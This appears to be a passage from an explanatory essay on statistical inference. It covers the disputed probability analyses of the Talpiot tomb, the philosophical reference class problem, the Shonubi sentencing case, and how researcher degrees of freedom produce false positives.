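The Greek inscription affects the result most, and its effect depends on a chain of inferences. The ossuary expert Levi Rahmani had read it as "of Mariamene, who is also called Mara". In 2002 the biblical scholar François Bovon had identified a woman called Mariamne, in a fourth-century version of the Acts of Philip, as Mary Magdalene. Mara can mean "lord" or "master" in Aramaic, which might suit a religious leader. Feuerverger therefore assumed that this form of Mary fitted Mary Magdalene better than any other known form, and that very few other women could have used it.

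Fuchs doubts that a list drawn up before the find would have included a woman merely because she attended the burial. If Mariamenou [η] Mara counts as "other", the tomb's relevance-and-rareness value rises 188-fold. Ingermanson (2008), another commentator, points out that Mary Magdalene appears in the New Testament as Mariam four times and Maria ten times, but never by a rarer name. On that evidence, the inscription is no more likely to refer to her than to any of the roughly 8,500 other Marys of Jerusalem.

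Feuerverger has a good case for listing Mary Magdalene, since the gospels place her close to Jesus throughout and at the crucifixion. His choice of name form is much harder to defend. His own rule requires him to choose spellings without regard to which ones came from the tomb. But the only woman called Mariamenou in Ilan's lexicon is the one in this tomb, so nobody could have listed that form before 1980.

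Matya received the neutral value because the name occurs several times in the ancestry that the New Testament gives for Jesus. Fuchs observes that a Simon in its place would have scored the same, even though Jesus had a brother called Simon who was on the list of disqualifying people. Feuerverger replies that this is correct, because that brother died after ossuaries had gone out of use, so a Simon in the tomb would have been someone else. Using the neutral value still means assuming that an unrecorded Matthew was as likely in this family's tomb as in any other.

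Yehuda bar Yeshua is a more serious problem, because no early source mentions a son of Jesus. Feuerverger says he had no clear idea at first what to do with this inscription and "tentatively set it aside". He adds that he would hardly have allowed for it in a list made in advance, since the possibility would never have occurred to him. Later he realised that his method effectively gives it a value of 1, which he describes as "absolute neutrality". Ingermanson argues that it should count against the tomb being that of Jesus's family, because Jesus's brothers became influential in the early movement, a son would probably have done so too, and someone would have mentioned him. This seems right whatever one's religious views, and it makes the proper likelihood ratio less than 1.

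Yoseh is rare only if it is treated as a separate name from Joseph. Mark's gospel calls Jesus's brother Joses and Matthew's calls him Joseph, and Feuerverger follows Mark as the earlier source. Ingermanson replies that any family would need a different form of the name for a Joseph whose father was also called Joseph, so finding a Yoseh in a tomb that also names a Yehosef is less surprising than 7 in 46 would suggest. The two names may also belong to one man. Rahmani thought the similarity between Yoseh's and Marya's ossuaries might mean that they were Yehuda's grandparents, which would make Yoseh the Yehosef of the other inscription. Feuerverger assumes that Yoseh and Yehosef were different people and accepts that the result is not significant without this assumption.

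James Tabor, a historian who supports the identification, defends this approach in *The Case for a "Jesus Family Tomb" in East Talpiot*. He starts from the historical record and asks who the Yoseh in Jesus's life was, rather than starting from the ossuaries, where the possibilities are endless. That question has a specific answer, the brother named in Mark. But it arises only because the tomb contains a Yoseh, and the same question about Matya has no such answer.

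Scholars have even used the same inscription in opposite ways. Feuerverger gives "Yeshua bar Yehosef" a bonus. Elliott and Kilty (2008) report in *Inside the Numbers of the Talpiot Tomb* that the archaeologist Rachel Hachlili considers it a reason to reject the tomb, on the grounds that the New Testament never calls Jesus "son of" anyone when it names him. They list her argument among claims they find doubtful or unsupported.

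### What the sensitivity runs left fixed

Feuerverger recalculated the p-value under more than thirty variations. Changing one setting at a time moved it between 0.0002, when he halved the frequency of Mariamenou [η] Mara, and 0.0027, when he added Cleopas to the list. He then combined changes, each time keeping the ones that weakened the result most:

| Changes, each added to those above it | p-value |
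|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.0006 |
| Add Cleopas as a candidate | 0.0027 |
| Add Joanna and Martha | 0.0067 |
| Remove the bonus for "Jesus son of Joseph" | 0.0075 |
| Halve the factor of 5 for unrecorded sons | 0.0087 |
| Double the values of Mariamenou [η] Mara and Yoseh | 0.035 |

Even the last figure is below 0.05, and Feuerverger describes his conclusion as robust to moderate variations. But every run keeps Mary Magdalene on the list with Mariamenou [η] Mara as her best-fitting name, treats Yoseh and Yehosef as separate people, and sets Yehuda bar Yeshua aside. He acknowledges elsewhere that dropping either of the first two assumptions removes the significance, and that letting Yehuda count against the tomb would lead to "a quite different conclusion". The runs therefore show that the small settings matter little, but the p-value of 0.0006 depends on these three choices, which were the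 same in every run.

### The rival answers

Höfling and Wasserman estimated the probability of finding at least one interesting tomb by chance. They counted a tomb as interesting if it held a Jesus and at least three other names, in any form, from a list including Mary, Salome, James and Joseph. With 100 excavated tombs of six ossuaries each, the probability was between 0.16 and 0.39, depending on the length of the list and the ratio of men to women. Requiring "Jesus son of Joseph" lowered it to 0.01, while allowing any Jesus and assuming 1,000 tombs raised it to 0.82.

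They prefer the looser requirement because a plain "Jesus" would also have caught people's attention. That is plausible, but they too chose their definition after the find, and their range is wide. Feuerverger objects that counting every form of a common name equally leaves the test little chance of detecting the family's tomb if it exists. A p-value of 0.39 from such a test is therefore weak evidence that the tomb isn't the family's.

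Höfling and Wasserman also calculated posterior probabilities, starting from prior odds of 1 to 1,099. They weighted each person by how likely that person was to be in the family's tomb. Among the men in their neutral scenario, Jesus has a weight of 20, James and Joses have 3 each, and all unlisted men together have 3. This scenario gives a posterior of 3.4%. They then assumed that an unfamiliar form of Mary has a probability of 1 in 10 in this family and 1 in 80 elsewhere, which multiplies the odds by 8 and raises the posterior to 21.8%. In a "very optimistic" scenario, which they say was shaped largely by the tomb's contents, Jesus and his mother are certain to be there and unlisted people have no weight. The posterior is then 64.1%.

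These three posteriors imply likelihood ratios of about 39, 306 and 1,960. In the neutral scenario, Matthew and Judas have weights equal to their population frequencies, 0.025 and 0.068, whereas a brother has a weight of 3. Once Jesus has been drawn, the next man has about a 0.3% chance of being a Matthew, compared with 2.5% in the population. Finding a Matya, a form of Matthew, is therefore strong evidence against the tomb being that of Jesus's family, whereas the name is neutral in Feuerverger's scoring.

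Kilty and Elliott (2007), in *Probability, Statistics, and the Talpiot Tomb*, arrived at a posterior of 48.7%. As Fuchs describes the calculation, they listed 32 equally probable combinations of names that might appear in the family's tomb, all including Jesus son of Joseph, and treated Mariamenou [η] Mara, Matya and Yehuda bar Yeshua as irrelevant. They considered their result comparable to Feuerverger's conclusion, although the odds in his paper imply more than 99%. Fuchs suggests that they had only fragmentary information about Feuerverger's results.

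Kilty described a later version on the website The Bible and Interpretation. That version starts from a prior probability of 0.001 and uses only the names Jesus son of Joseph, Joses and Mary. These give "a likelihood of 460", which Kilty says makes the posterior 46%. If 460 is a likelihood ratio, the posterior odds are 0.46 to 1, which is a probability of 32%. The posterior is 46% only if 460 is the probability of the names in the family's tomb divided by their overall probability.

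Ingermanson chose a different reference class, the men called Jesus son of Joseph who died in Jerusalem during the period. He estimated that there were about 128, so the chance that the one in the tomb is Jesus of Nazareth starts at 1 in 128. He then simulated tombs under each hypothesis, accepting any form of Mary for the mother and giving Mary Magdalene no special name. The other names raised the probability only slightly. The upper bound for the posterior was about 2%, which implies a likelihood ratio of only 2.6, and the highest figure in any variant was 5.67%.

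Some of Ingermanson's inputs also favour his conclusion. He assumed that Jesus was less likely than other men to have had a son and less likely to have been buried in a rock-cut tomb. He drew each relative probability at random between 0 and 1, so on average he treated each as half as likely for Jesus as for other men. He has reasons for both assumptions, but he calls such matters "irreducibly subjective", and many historians would set the probabilities even lower.

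How Yoseh is classified can move the estimate from improbable to roughly even. Lutgen's follow-up article, *The James Ossuary in Talpiot* (2015), gives the estimates from an earlier article of the same name as 47% if Yoseh is a rare name and 3% if it is a variant of Joseph. Treating Marya as a less common form as well raises the 47% to 68%. Going from 3% to 47% multiplies the odds by about 29, but by Feuerverger's count of ossuaries, a form like Yoseh is only 6.6 times (46/7) as rare as Joseph in general. If nothing else in the model changed, that factor would raise 3% to about 17%.

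| Analysis | Treatment of the disputed names | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feuerverger, baseline | Mariamenou [η] Mara fits Mary Magdalene best; Yoseh is rare; Matya and Yehuda are neutral | p = 0.0006 |
| Fuchs | Mariamenou [η] Mara is "other" | Relevance-and-rareness value 188 times higher |
| Höfling and Wasserman, p-values | All forms of a name count equally | p = 0.16 to 0.39 |
| Höfling and Wasserman, posteriors | Neutral; credit for an unfamiliar form of Mary; very optimistic | 3.4%; 21.8%; 64.1% |
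| Kilty and Elliott | Mariamenou [η] Mara, Matya and Yehuda are irrelevant | 48.7% |
| Ingermanson | Any form of Mary fits the mother; a son counts against the tomb | About 2% at most |
| Lutgen, reporting an earlier article | Yoseh is a rare name; Yoseh is a variant of Joseph | 47%; 3% |

The posterior probabilities range from about 2% to 64% for the same six inscriptions. Lutgen's website *The Talpiot Tomb* (2012) concludes that the estimates "mostly just reflect the long list of non-statistical factual assumptions" behind them.

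The critics also made mistakes. Fuchs wrongly says that replacing the men in the tomb with Yoseh son of Matya, Jacob and Yoseph would give a more surprising result, though none is named Jesus. The example is meant to show that the score rewards rare names instead of a good match with the family. But Feuerverger's rules give no credit for the son of an "other" father, so this Yoseh gets none. The value for the substituted men is therefore about 38 times higher than for the men actually found, and a higher value means a less surprising result.

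### The defence and the withdrawal

Feuerverger agreed that post hoc choice was the central difficulty. He acknowledged that he had seen the names before he made his lists, and he set out each assumption so that readers could judge it. He wrote that he had tried hard to reason as if he had not seen the names, but that "no convincing or irrefutable proof of such objectivity can ever be offered".

He also left out several coincidences that would have strengthened his case. For example, Joseph, Jesus and Judah can be ordered as grandfather, father and son in six ways, and the tomb has the only order that does not immediately conflict with what the New Testament says about the family. He had not hypothesised this order beforehand and gave it no weight. This restraint is commendable, but it does not correct for the choices he did include.

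Feuerverger gave up the claim of significance in the discussion. He had linked Mariamenou [η] Mara with Mary Magdalene partly because he was told that Bovon was on record as saying Mariamne was most likely Mary Magdalene's actual name. After the film, Bovon clarified: "I do not believe that Mariamne is the real name of Mary of Magdalene." His interest had been in literary traditions, not history. According to Feuerverger, Jacobovici had inadvertently misinterpreted Bovon's remarks and passed them on out of context. Without them, Feuerverger no longer considered the link adequately justified, and he wrote that his method could not show the find to be statistically significant "in any meaningful way".

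Feuerverger still considered the question open. At a symposium in Jerusalem in January 2008, Jonathan Price, a specialist in Greek inscriptions, suggested that the ossuary read "Mariam also known as Mara". Feuerverger thought that this reading, if correct, could replace Bovon's supposed testimony with something considerably stronger. But it removes the rare form Mariamenou, which had produced the low value. He accepted that experts would first have to agree on how to read the inscription.

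### The tomb next door

In June 2010 a team that included Jacobovici and Tabor examined a second tomb, about 60 metres from the first. Religious authorities would not allow anyone to enter it or touch the bones, so the team drilled a hole 20 centimetres wide through the floor of the apartment building above and put a camera through on a robotic arm. *The tomb next door* (Feuerverger, 2013) describes what they saw. One of the seven ossuaries has a carving that may be a fish with a human head at its mouth, a possible reference to Jonah, whose escape from the fish Christians read as a sign of resurrection. Another has four lines in Greek letters that may be a plea to God to raise someone from the dead. A third is inscribed "Mara".

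Specialists dispute both the image and the text. Some think the fish is actually a jar or a funerary monument. A newspaper report from 1981, when archaeologists first entered the tomb, briefly mentions architectural images and a vase. The fish is also not known to have been a Christian symbol until much later.

Feuerverger argues that the second tomb was partly a confirmatory experiment. The first tomb had suggested a hypothesis, and the team then chose one neighbouring tomb without knowing its images or inscriptions. He admits that this was not the ideal test, because it could not show directly whose tomb the first one was. He does not quantify the new evidence, but concludes that, for anyone who accepts the proposed readings, it can only raise the probability that the first tomb belonged to the family.

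The team chose the tomb in advance, but nobody had written down which contents would count for or against the hypothesis. Feuerverger partly concedes this weakness in the argument, and he doubts that any list could have anticipated what they found. He says a name such as Joseph of Arimathea, the follower who supplied the burial place, might have been a candidate for a second tomb. No such name turned up, and he did not count its absence, which should have lowered the probability at least slightly.

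The 2013 paper also revisits the Greek inscription, which a 2010 scholarly catalogue of the region's ancient inscriptions gives as "Mariame and Mara" or "Mariam who is also Mara". Rahmani accepted the correction. The epigrapher Christopher Rollston, writing for The Bible and Interpretation, also reads "Mariam and Mara". On any of these readings, the name that had driven the 2008 result does not appear in the tomb.

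Feuerverger then considers whether the ossuary held two women. He argues that the New Testament suggests a natural pair, Mary and Martha, since Mara can be a short form of Martha. Of the 317 women in the lexicon, 74 are called Mary and 28 Martha or Mara, so the value for the pair is 2 × 74/317 × 28/317, or 1 in 24. His earlier value for the single name Mariamenou [η] Mara was 1 in 188.

Yet in 2008 Feuerverger had considered Martha a remote possibility, because she came from Bethany and would probably have been buried in her own family's tomb. He had also noted a belief that archaeologists had found her ossuary elsewhere. She became half of the most plausible pair only after the inscription was read as naming a second woman, Mara. Feuerverger did not take the calculation further. In 2013 he concluded that the identification is "at least a possibility" and deserves serious consideration.

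Since then the discussion has turned to a privately owned ossuary inscribed "James son of Joseph brother of Jesus". In 2012 an Israeli court found no evidence that it was a forgery, but did not declare it authentic. Feuerverger saw no credible evidence in 2008 that it came from the Talpiot tomb, but its supporters believe it did, and in December 2019 The Bible and Interpretation published an article by Tabor on the "probable connection". Lutgen calculates that adding just the name James to the tomb would raise the 3% estimate to 32%, the 47% to 92% and the 68% to 96%. Admitting this one ossuary would multiply the odds by 11 to 15.

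## Is there a correct reference class?

Feuerverger's result for the Talpiot tomb ranged from about 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 182, depending on how many tombs he counted. Ingermanson counted men called Jesus instead of tombs. If one of these classes were correct, using another would be a mistake. Since the logician John Venn discussed the difficulty in 1866, philosophers have been looking for a rule that picks out the right class. Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher of science, named it the problem of the reference class in 1949.

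Every case belongs to many classes, and the outcome may have a different frequency in each. In *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, Devanesan (2023) imagines a patient from a population in which 3% of people have a heart attack. She may have diabetes, smoke or be an athlete, and each of these groups has its own rate. Nobody has a rate for people who share everything her doctor knows about her, because she is probably the only such person.

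### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

Reichenbach recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer observations, so chance affects its rate more.

The wallet with the gym card shows the trade-off. Suppose its pharmacy receipt comes from a shop near the gym and was printed at 7.40 in the morning. If the wallet isn't Helen's, its owner is somebody who shops near the gym before eight. The clerk has a survey of 1,000 travellers' wallets, which includes 100 from people who shop near the gym, nine of whom shop there before eight. The clerk doesn't know the true shares in the third column. The errors are in percentage points, measured against the 8% for early shoppers:

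| Class | Wallets surveyed | True share with the gym card | Typical error from chance | Error from using a wider class | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All travellers | 1,000 | 2% | 0.4 | 6 | 6.0 |
| People who shop near the gym | 100 | 6% | 2.4 | 2 | 3.1 |
| People who shop there before eight | 9 | 8% | 9.0 | 0 | 9.0 |

The chance error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the true share and n is the number of wallets. The combined error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors. This combined error is smallest for the middle class, even though the narrowest class fits the case best.

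With nine wallets, there is a 47% chance that none contains the card. If none does, the clerk would divide Helen's 0.8 by zero and conclude that the wallet is certainly hers. The true shares give likelihood ratios of 40, 13 and 10, which turn prior odds of 1 to 20 into probabilities of 67%, 40% and 33%.

Reichenbach's advice is sensible, but "reliable" leaves open how much chance error to accept, and the clerk cannot fill in the fifth column without knowing the true shares. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, adds that narrowing helps only if the extra feature is relevant, meaning that the outcome differs on average between cases with and without it. Splitting a class by an irrelevant feature only makes the sample smaller. For Franklin, the ideal class contains the cases that share all the relevant features.

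### When two classes conflict

Often there are no data on that ideal class. Franklin quotes an old puzzle about Jones, a Texan philosopher, in which 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires and nobody has data on Texan philosophers. Franklin says the problem of combining the two figures is unsolved. Reichenbach himself advised making no judgement in such cases.

If being a Texan and being a philosopher are independent, both among millionaires and among everyone else, then Jones's odds of being a millionaire are the odds for Texans times the odds for philosophers, divided by the odds for the whole population. If half of all people are millionaires, his chance is 50%. If only 1% are, philosophers are as likely as anyone else to be millionaires, and his chance is 99%. But without data on Texan philosophers, nobody can check that the features are independent. Devanesan makes a similar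 point about a patient who takes two drugs. Their effects may add up, cancel out or cause harm, so knowing what each does alone is not enough to predict what they do together.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, use a puzzle about a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, only 10 of whom paid. Ten of the crowd were Boy Scouts, nine of whom paid, and three were Canadians, two of whom paid. Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he did not pay is 99% based on the whole crowd, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

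These particular numbers settle the conflict, though Roth and Tolbert present it as one that the data cannot settle. Nine paying Scouts and two paying Canadians would make 11 people if none were both, but only 10 people paid, so at least one payer was both. Alfred is the only person who was both, so he paid. If 20 people had paid, the counts would not settle the conflict. The counts behind the rates are therefore worth checking before concluding that the data cannot settle a case.

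Philosophers call the step from a frequency to a single case direct inference, and several have proposed rules for it. In *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, Thorn starts with a default rule. If 5% of dogs have fleas, the probability that a neighbour's dog, Flint, has them is 5%. But Flint is a dachshund, so if the rate for dachshunds is different, it overrides the rate for dogs. Ignoring more specific information can be insulting as well as inaccurate. Roth and Tolbert recount how a woman at a Washington club mistook the historian John Hope Franklin, a black member, for an attendant and ordered him to fetch her coat. Most of the attendants were black and few members were, but all the attendants wore uniforms and Franklin did not.

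If two overlapping classes give 40% and 60% and nothing else is known, Thorn considers it reasonable to conclude that the probability lies between them. This is a sensible default, but the probability can fall outside that range. Alfred's two groups suggest a 10% to 33% chance that he hasn't paid, when the chance is zero.

Preferring narrow classes also creates a difficulty, because the narrowest class contains only Flint. The share of its members with fleas is either zero or one, and nobody knows which. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed stating each frequency as a range, so the class containing only Flint gets the range from 0 to 1. A narrower class does not override a broader one if the broader class's range fits inside the narrower one's. Suppose 25% of Californians have degrees, and the share among southern Californians is known only to lie between 10% and 40%. The 25% fits inside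 that range, so it still applies to a southern Californian. Thorn argues that Kyburg's condition allows some inferences it should block, and proposes a stricter one.

A worse class consists of Flint and all the dachshunds that died before the age of twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and almost none of its members reach twelve, but that is no evidence of how long Flint will live. Thorn explains that earlier theories excluded such classes by requiring "projectable" categories, without specifying what makes a category projectable. He offers criteria of relevance instead. The obvious fault in this class is that somebody used the dogs' lifespans to choose its members.

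### Whether another theory of probability avoids the problem

Reichenbach defined probability as a frequency in a class, so probability on his account depends on the class chosen. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the main rival accounts have the same problem. The classical account, for example, defines an event's probability as the proportion of equally possible cases in which it happens. That proportion depends on how one divides up the cases. Rolling a six is one of six cases if each face of the die counts as a case, but one of two if the cases are "six" and "not six".

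On the logical account, probability is the degree to which evidence supports a statement. Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which supports the claim that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which supports the opposite. Using all the evidence helps only if logic also determines how strongly the two facts together support the claim. On the propensity account, probability is the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and somebody must decide which features belong to the set-up. A patient's tendency to have a heart attack may depend on whether the description includes her diabetes, her smoking or both.

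Subjectivists treat probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, or credences. This account is the closest to Bayesian practice, and Devanesan describes a dilemma that Hájek raises for it. If credences only have to obey the rules of probability, a person may be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, as long as they give a 1% chance to its not exploding. This avoids the reference class problem but gives a doctor no guidance. If credences must instead match known frequencies, the reference class problem returns, because the doctor has to decide which frequencies to match.

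Hájek partly solves the problem by treating conditional probability as basic. On this view, the probability of a heart attack given diabetes and the probability given regular exercise can both be correct, and there is no further question of which is the patient's real probability. This removes the philosophical puzzle, but Hájek accepts that we still have to decide which probability to act on. Devanesan goes further and says that without evidence of how two causes interact, there is no rational credence. That seems too strong, since a doctor can consider several plausible interactions and check whether they all lead to the same decision.

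### Letting the data compare the classes

Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, proposes a more practical approach for courts. Choosing too narrow a class is like drawing a curve through every point on a graph, because in both cases one mistakes chance variation for a real pattern. Choosing too broad a class is like fitting a straight line to curved data, which misses a real pattern. Statisticians have formulas for comparing curves, and Cheng would use them to compare classes. Nobody knows how to find the best possible class, but a court only has to decide which side's class is better.

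Franklin identifies Akaike's Information Criterion as the kind of formula Cheng has in mind. It scores a model as 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of quantities the model estimates, L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting values, and a lower score is better. Suppose the gym card appears in 20 of the 1,000 wallets in the clerk's survey, including six of the 100 from people who shop near the gym and one of the nine from early shoppers. Using separate rates for people who do and don't shop near the gym, instead of a single rate for everyone, lowers the score from 198.1 to 193.7, so that split is worth making. Splitting the 100 wallets further into early and later shoppers raises their score from 47.4 to 49.0, so that split isn't worth making. The criterion therefore favours the middle class, which is also the result from the table, but it doesn't use the true shares.

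Franklin accepts this method as respectable but considers its theoretical basis weak, and notes that statisticians have other methods that give similar predictions. The method also depends on which splits someone thought to test.

Hierarchical models avoid choosing a single class. They estimate a rate for each small group but pull it towards the rate of a larger one, and the smaller the group, the stronger the pull. For the early shoppers, a simple version is:

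estimated share = (cards found + 50 × 0.06) / (wallets surveyed + 50)

The 0.06 is the share among everyone who shops near the gym. The 50 gives this wider information the same weight as 50 extra wallets, which is appropriate if such subgroups typically differ from the wider group by about three percentage points. In practice, an analyst would estimate the weight from many subgroups.

If none of the nine wallets contains a card, the estimated share is 5.1%, and if one does, it is 6.8%. Helen's likelihood ratio is then about 16 or 12, respectively, whereas the nine wallets alone would give infinity or 7. With 72 cards in 900 wallets, the estimate would be 7.9%, close to the group's own 8%. This improves on choosing a single class, but the analyst must still decide which larger group to use. The early shoppers might have more in common with early commuters elsewhere than with people who shop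 near the gym at noon.

### Many predictions at once

Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital that uses a statistical model to predict which patients will need to return. Each prediction has its own reference class problem, so two models could match all the available statistics and still give different predictions for thousands of patients. Roth and Tolbert show that the hospital can resolve most of these differences.

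They call a model consistent with a class if its average prediction for the class is close to the observed rate. Suppose two models are consistent with every class checked so far, but their predictions differ by more than a margin ε for at least a share ε of patients. The hospital collects those patients into a new class and splits it in two according to which model gives the higher probability. At least one of the two parts contains a share ε/2 or more of all patients. Within that part, the models' average predictions differ by more than ε, so the observed rate must be more than ε/2 away from at least one of them.

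For example, one model might predict that 20% of these patients will return and the other 40%. If 38% return, the first model is wrong about this class, and correcting it reduces its average squared error. The hospital can repeat the procedure, but because squared error cannot fall below zero, the number of rounds is limited and is at most proportional to 1/ε³. For models that start with a squared error of 0.1 or less, Roth and Tolbert calculate that, ignoring constant factors, about 800 rounds and 34,000 cases would bring the predictions within five percentage points of each other for 95% of patients, with 95% confidence.

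The procedure forms the new classes from the models' predictions and then tests them on fresh outcomes, so nobody picks a class because its outcomes are convenient. But Roth and Tolbert do not claim to solve the individual case. Both models may give a patient a 30% chance of returning even though she belongs to an unnoticed subgroup in which 50% return. The procedure also needs many observed outcomes of the kind it predicts, and a court has none when it must estimate what one man carried on seven undetected trips.

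### Eight trips from Lagos

Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen who worked as a toll collector on New York's George Washington Bridge, landed at John F. Kennedy Airport on December 10, 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in 103 balloons in his digestive tract. His passport and work records pointed to seven earlier smuggling trips, which he could not have paid for on his $12,000 salary. Federal guidelines tied his sentence to the total quantity he had smuggled, including heroin that nobody had seen or charged him with importing.

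The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, multiplied 427.4 grams by eight. The result, 3,419.2 grams, put Shonubi in the band for 3 to 10 kilograms, and the judge sentenced him to 151 months. The amount from the last trip alone would have given a sentencing range of 78 to 97 months. The appeal court rejected the multiplication as surmise and sent the case back.

Weinstein (1995) describes the government's second attempt in *United States v. Shonubi*. Its statistician, David Boyum, obtained the weights of heroin recovered from 117 Nigerians who had swallowed drugs and been arrested at the same airport between Shonubi's first and last trips. Their average load was 432.1 grams. A computer picked seven of the loads at random, added them up and repeated this 100,000 times. Boyum concluded that it was "99 percent probable" that Shonubi had imported more than 2,090.2 grams.

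Colyvan, Regan and Ferson made the case a standard example of the reference class problem with their article *Is it a crime to belong to a reference class*. They argue that Shonubi belonged to many classes besides that of Nigerian couriers at Kennedy Airport, and that the statistics alone don't justify choosing that one. Franklin asks why the court did not use toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, whose average load would presumably have been close to zero. He answers that being a drug courier, unlike collecting tolls, is relevant to how much heroin someone carries. Thorn also thinks a theory of direct inference can handle the case.

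Franklin's answer rules out the toll collectors as a reference class, but the couriers were still an imperfect match. The defence argued that smugglers carry more as they gain experience, and that customs officers are more likely to catch those with large loads. If half of all couriers carry 300 grams, half carry 500, and the chance of arrest is proportional to the load, then the average courier carries 400 grams but the average arrested courier carries 425. Repeating the draw 100,000 times cannot reveal this error, because every draw comes from the same 117 arrests. The 99% figure therefore accounts for chance variation between draws, but not for the possibility that the class is wrong.

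How much the choice of reference class matters depends on the threshold. To reach a total of 3,000 grams, Shonubi needed to have averaged 368 grams on the seven earlier trips, and a modest bias in the class could change the answer. To reach 1,000 grams, he needed only 82 grams a trip, about a fifth of the load found on him. A court-appointed panel of experts agreed that figures for other smugglers could not prove the amount on their own, but said that all the evidence together supported a total of at least 1,000 grams. Weinstein decided that the total was between 1,000 and 3,000 grams. An increase for lying under oath brought the sentence back to 151 months.

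The appeal court set it aside again. Newman (1997), in *United States v. Shonubi*, held that punishing a man for uncharged conduct required "specific evidence" of what he himself had done, and that records of 117 other people did not qualify. Weinstein had pointed out that the 427.4 grams was also an estimate, since a chemist had tested only four of the 103 balloons. Newman replied that this estimate was based on Shonubi's own conduct and that Shonubi had not objected to it.

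Newman's rule is a reasonable legal safeguard when uncharged conduct carries as severe a punishment under the guidelines as a conviction. The important statistical difference is that the chemist chose the four balloons at random from the ones in question, but the 117 couriers were not a random sample of all smuggling trips. Weinstein accepted the ruling and reduced the sentence in May 1997, according to Punch and Jurists' *U.S. v. Shonubi* (1997).

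### Reference class tennis

Forecasters call a dispute "reference class tennis" when each side keeps answering the other's reference class with one that suits its own prediction. Suppose a contractor promises to open a bridge on schedule and points out that eight of its last ten projects finished on time. A critic replies that only two of the country's last ten large bridges did. Both rates are correct, and the bridge belongs to both classes.

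The same dispute arises in court. Cheng describes a woman who develops cancer after a chemical spill and has to show that the spill doubled her risk. She wants a low background risk, so she compares herself with women under fifty who have no family history of cancer. The defendant wants a high one, so it emphasises that she smokes or takes hormone supplements. Cheng expects jurors to laugh at a class such as women who own blue handbags, like sushi and drive a red sedan. The parties know this and offer only plausible classes, so the jury's intuition is of little use in choosing between them.

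A forecaster with no stake in the bridge may be just as unsure which class to use. Suppose there are five plausible classes, with on-time rates of 20%, 35%, 50%, 65% and 80%. The forecaster can report the whole range. If she instead picks a class at random, before seeing its rate, her estimate may be far off in either direction but will average 50%. A contractor who looks at all five rates and picks the highest will say 80% every time. The contractor's method is biased and the forecaster's is not, even though both are equally unsure which class is right.

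Cheng's criterion does not remove this bias if the parties can search for a favourable reference class before they come to court. In a large sample, splitting the data by an irrelevant feature scores better than leaving it unsplit about 16% of the time under Akaike's formula, and half of those splits will favour the party that proposes them. A lawyer who tries ten irrelevant features that are unrelated to each other therefore has a 56% chance of finding at least one that helps the client and passes the test. The formula penalises each extra rate in the model that the lawyer presents, but it does not adjust for the nine other features the lawyer tried.

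## How can a single sincere analysis give a false positive?

Researchers can raise their error rates much as a lawyer does by trying ten ways of splitting the data, but unlike the lawyer, they may not notice. An ordinary experiment leaves many decisions open. In 2011 three researchers showed how far this can go with an experiment in which a Beatles song appeared to make students younger.

In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) had 20 students listen to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece that came free with Windows 7. The students then gave their dates of birth. After an adjustment for their fathers' ages, those who had heard the Beatles were 20.1 years old on average and the others were 21.5, with p = 0.040. A song cannot change a date of birth, so this was a false positive, a significant result when the null hypothesis is true.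 The data were real and the statistical test was standard.

Simmons and colleagues' first report met the publication standards of the time, but they then listed what it had left out. They had tested 34 students, some of whom had listened to a children's song, "Hot Potato". They had checked the results after roughly every ten students, with no rule for when to stop. They had also asked the students about eleven other things, including their father's age, the square root of 100 and whether they would enjoy eating at a diner. Without the adjustment for father's age, the gap between the groups shrank to 0.9 years and p rose to 0.33.

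They call such open decisions researcher degrees of freedom. To measure their effect, they simulated experiments in which nothing had any effect, 15,000 for each scenario, and counted how often at least one analysis gave p below 0.05:

| Decision left open | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Which of two related outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first 20 give no significant result | 7.7% |
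| Whether and how to take gender into account | 11.7% |
| Which of three experimental conditions to compare | 12.6% |
| The first two together | 14.4% |
| The first three together | 30.9% |
| All four together | 60.7% |

If the four decisions acted independently, the combined false-positive rate would be about 36%. The actual rate is higher, largely because the options multiply. Three outcomes, two sample sizes, three ways of treating gender and four comparisons between conditions make 72 possible analyses. Even at the stricter threshold of 0.01, the combined rate is 21.5%.

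Simmons and colleagues do not think researchers do this to deceive anyone. People who face an ambiguous decision tend to sincerely conclude that the right option is the one that gives the result they hoped for. But the researcher in the simulation runs many analyses, so someone who has run only one might feel safe.

### When the data choose the test

Gelman and Loken argue that running only one analysis gives no such safety. Write y for the data and φ for all the rules that turn the data into a result, such as whom to exclude, which groups to compare and what to adjust for. The test is then T(y; φ). If the researcher fixes φ in advance, a test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive 5% of the time. A researcher who fishes for significance computes T(y; φ₁), T(y; φ₂) and so on, and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think a third procedure is much more common:

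T(y; φ(y))

The researcher computes only one test, but the analysis choices φ depend on the data y, so different data would have led to a different test. The same is true of the clerk who opened the wallet before deciding what to count.

In one of their invented examples, a researcher expects Democrats to do better on maths questions about health care and Republicans to do better on questions about the military. A graph shows the pattern mainly among men, so the researcher tests the men, reasoning that men are more ideological. If the pattern had appeared mainly among women, the researcher would have tested the women, reasoning that women are more sensitive to context. Both theories are plausible, and the researcher runs only one test in either case.

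An analyst might look at a graph of two groups and test only the more promising one. If neither group has any real effect and their results are independent, the chance that this test gives p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. Testing both groups and reporting the better result has the same error rate, because the graph already showed the analyst which result was stronger.

Choosing φ by features of the data inflates the false positive rate when those features are related to the result. If the researcher had chosen the group with more people, the choice would still have depended on the data, but not on the size of the effect, and the rate would have stayed at 5%.

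### Red shirts and fertile days

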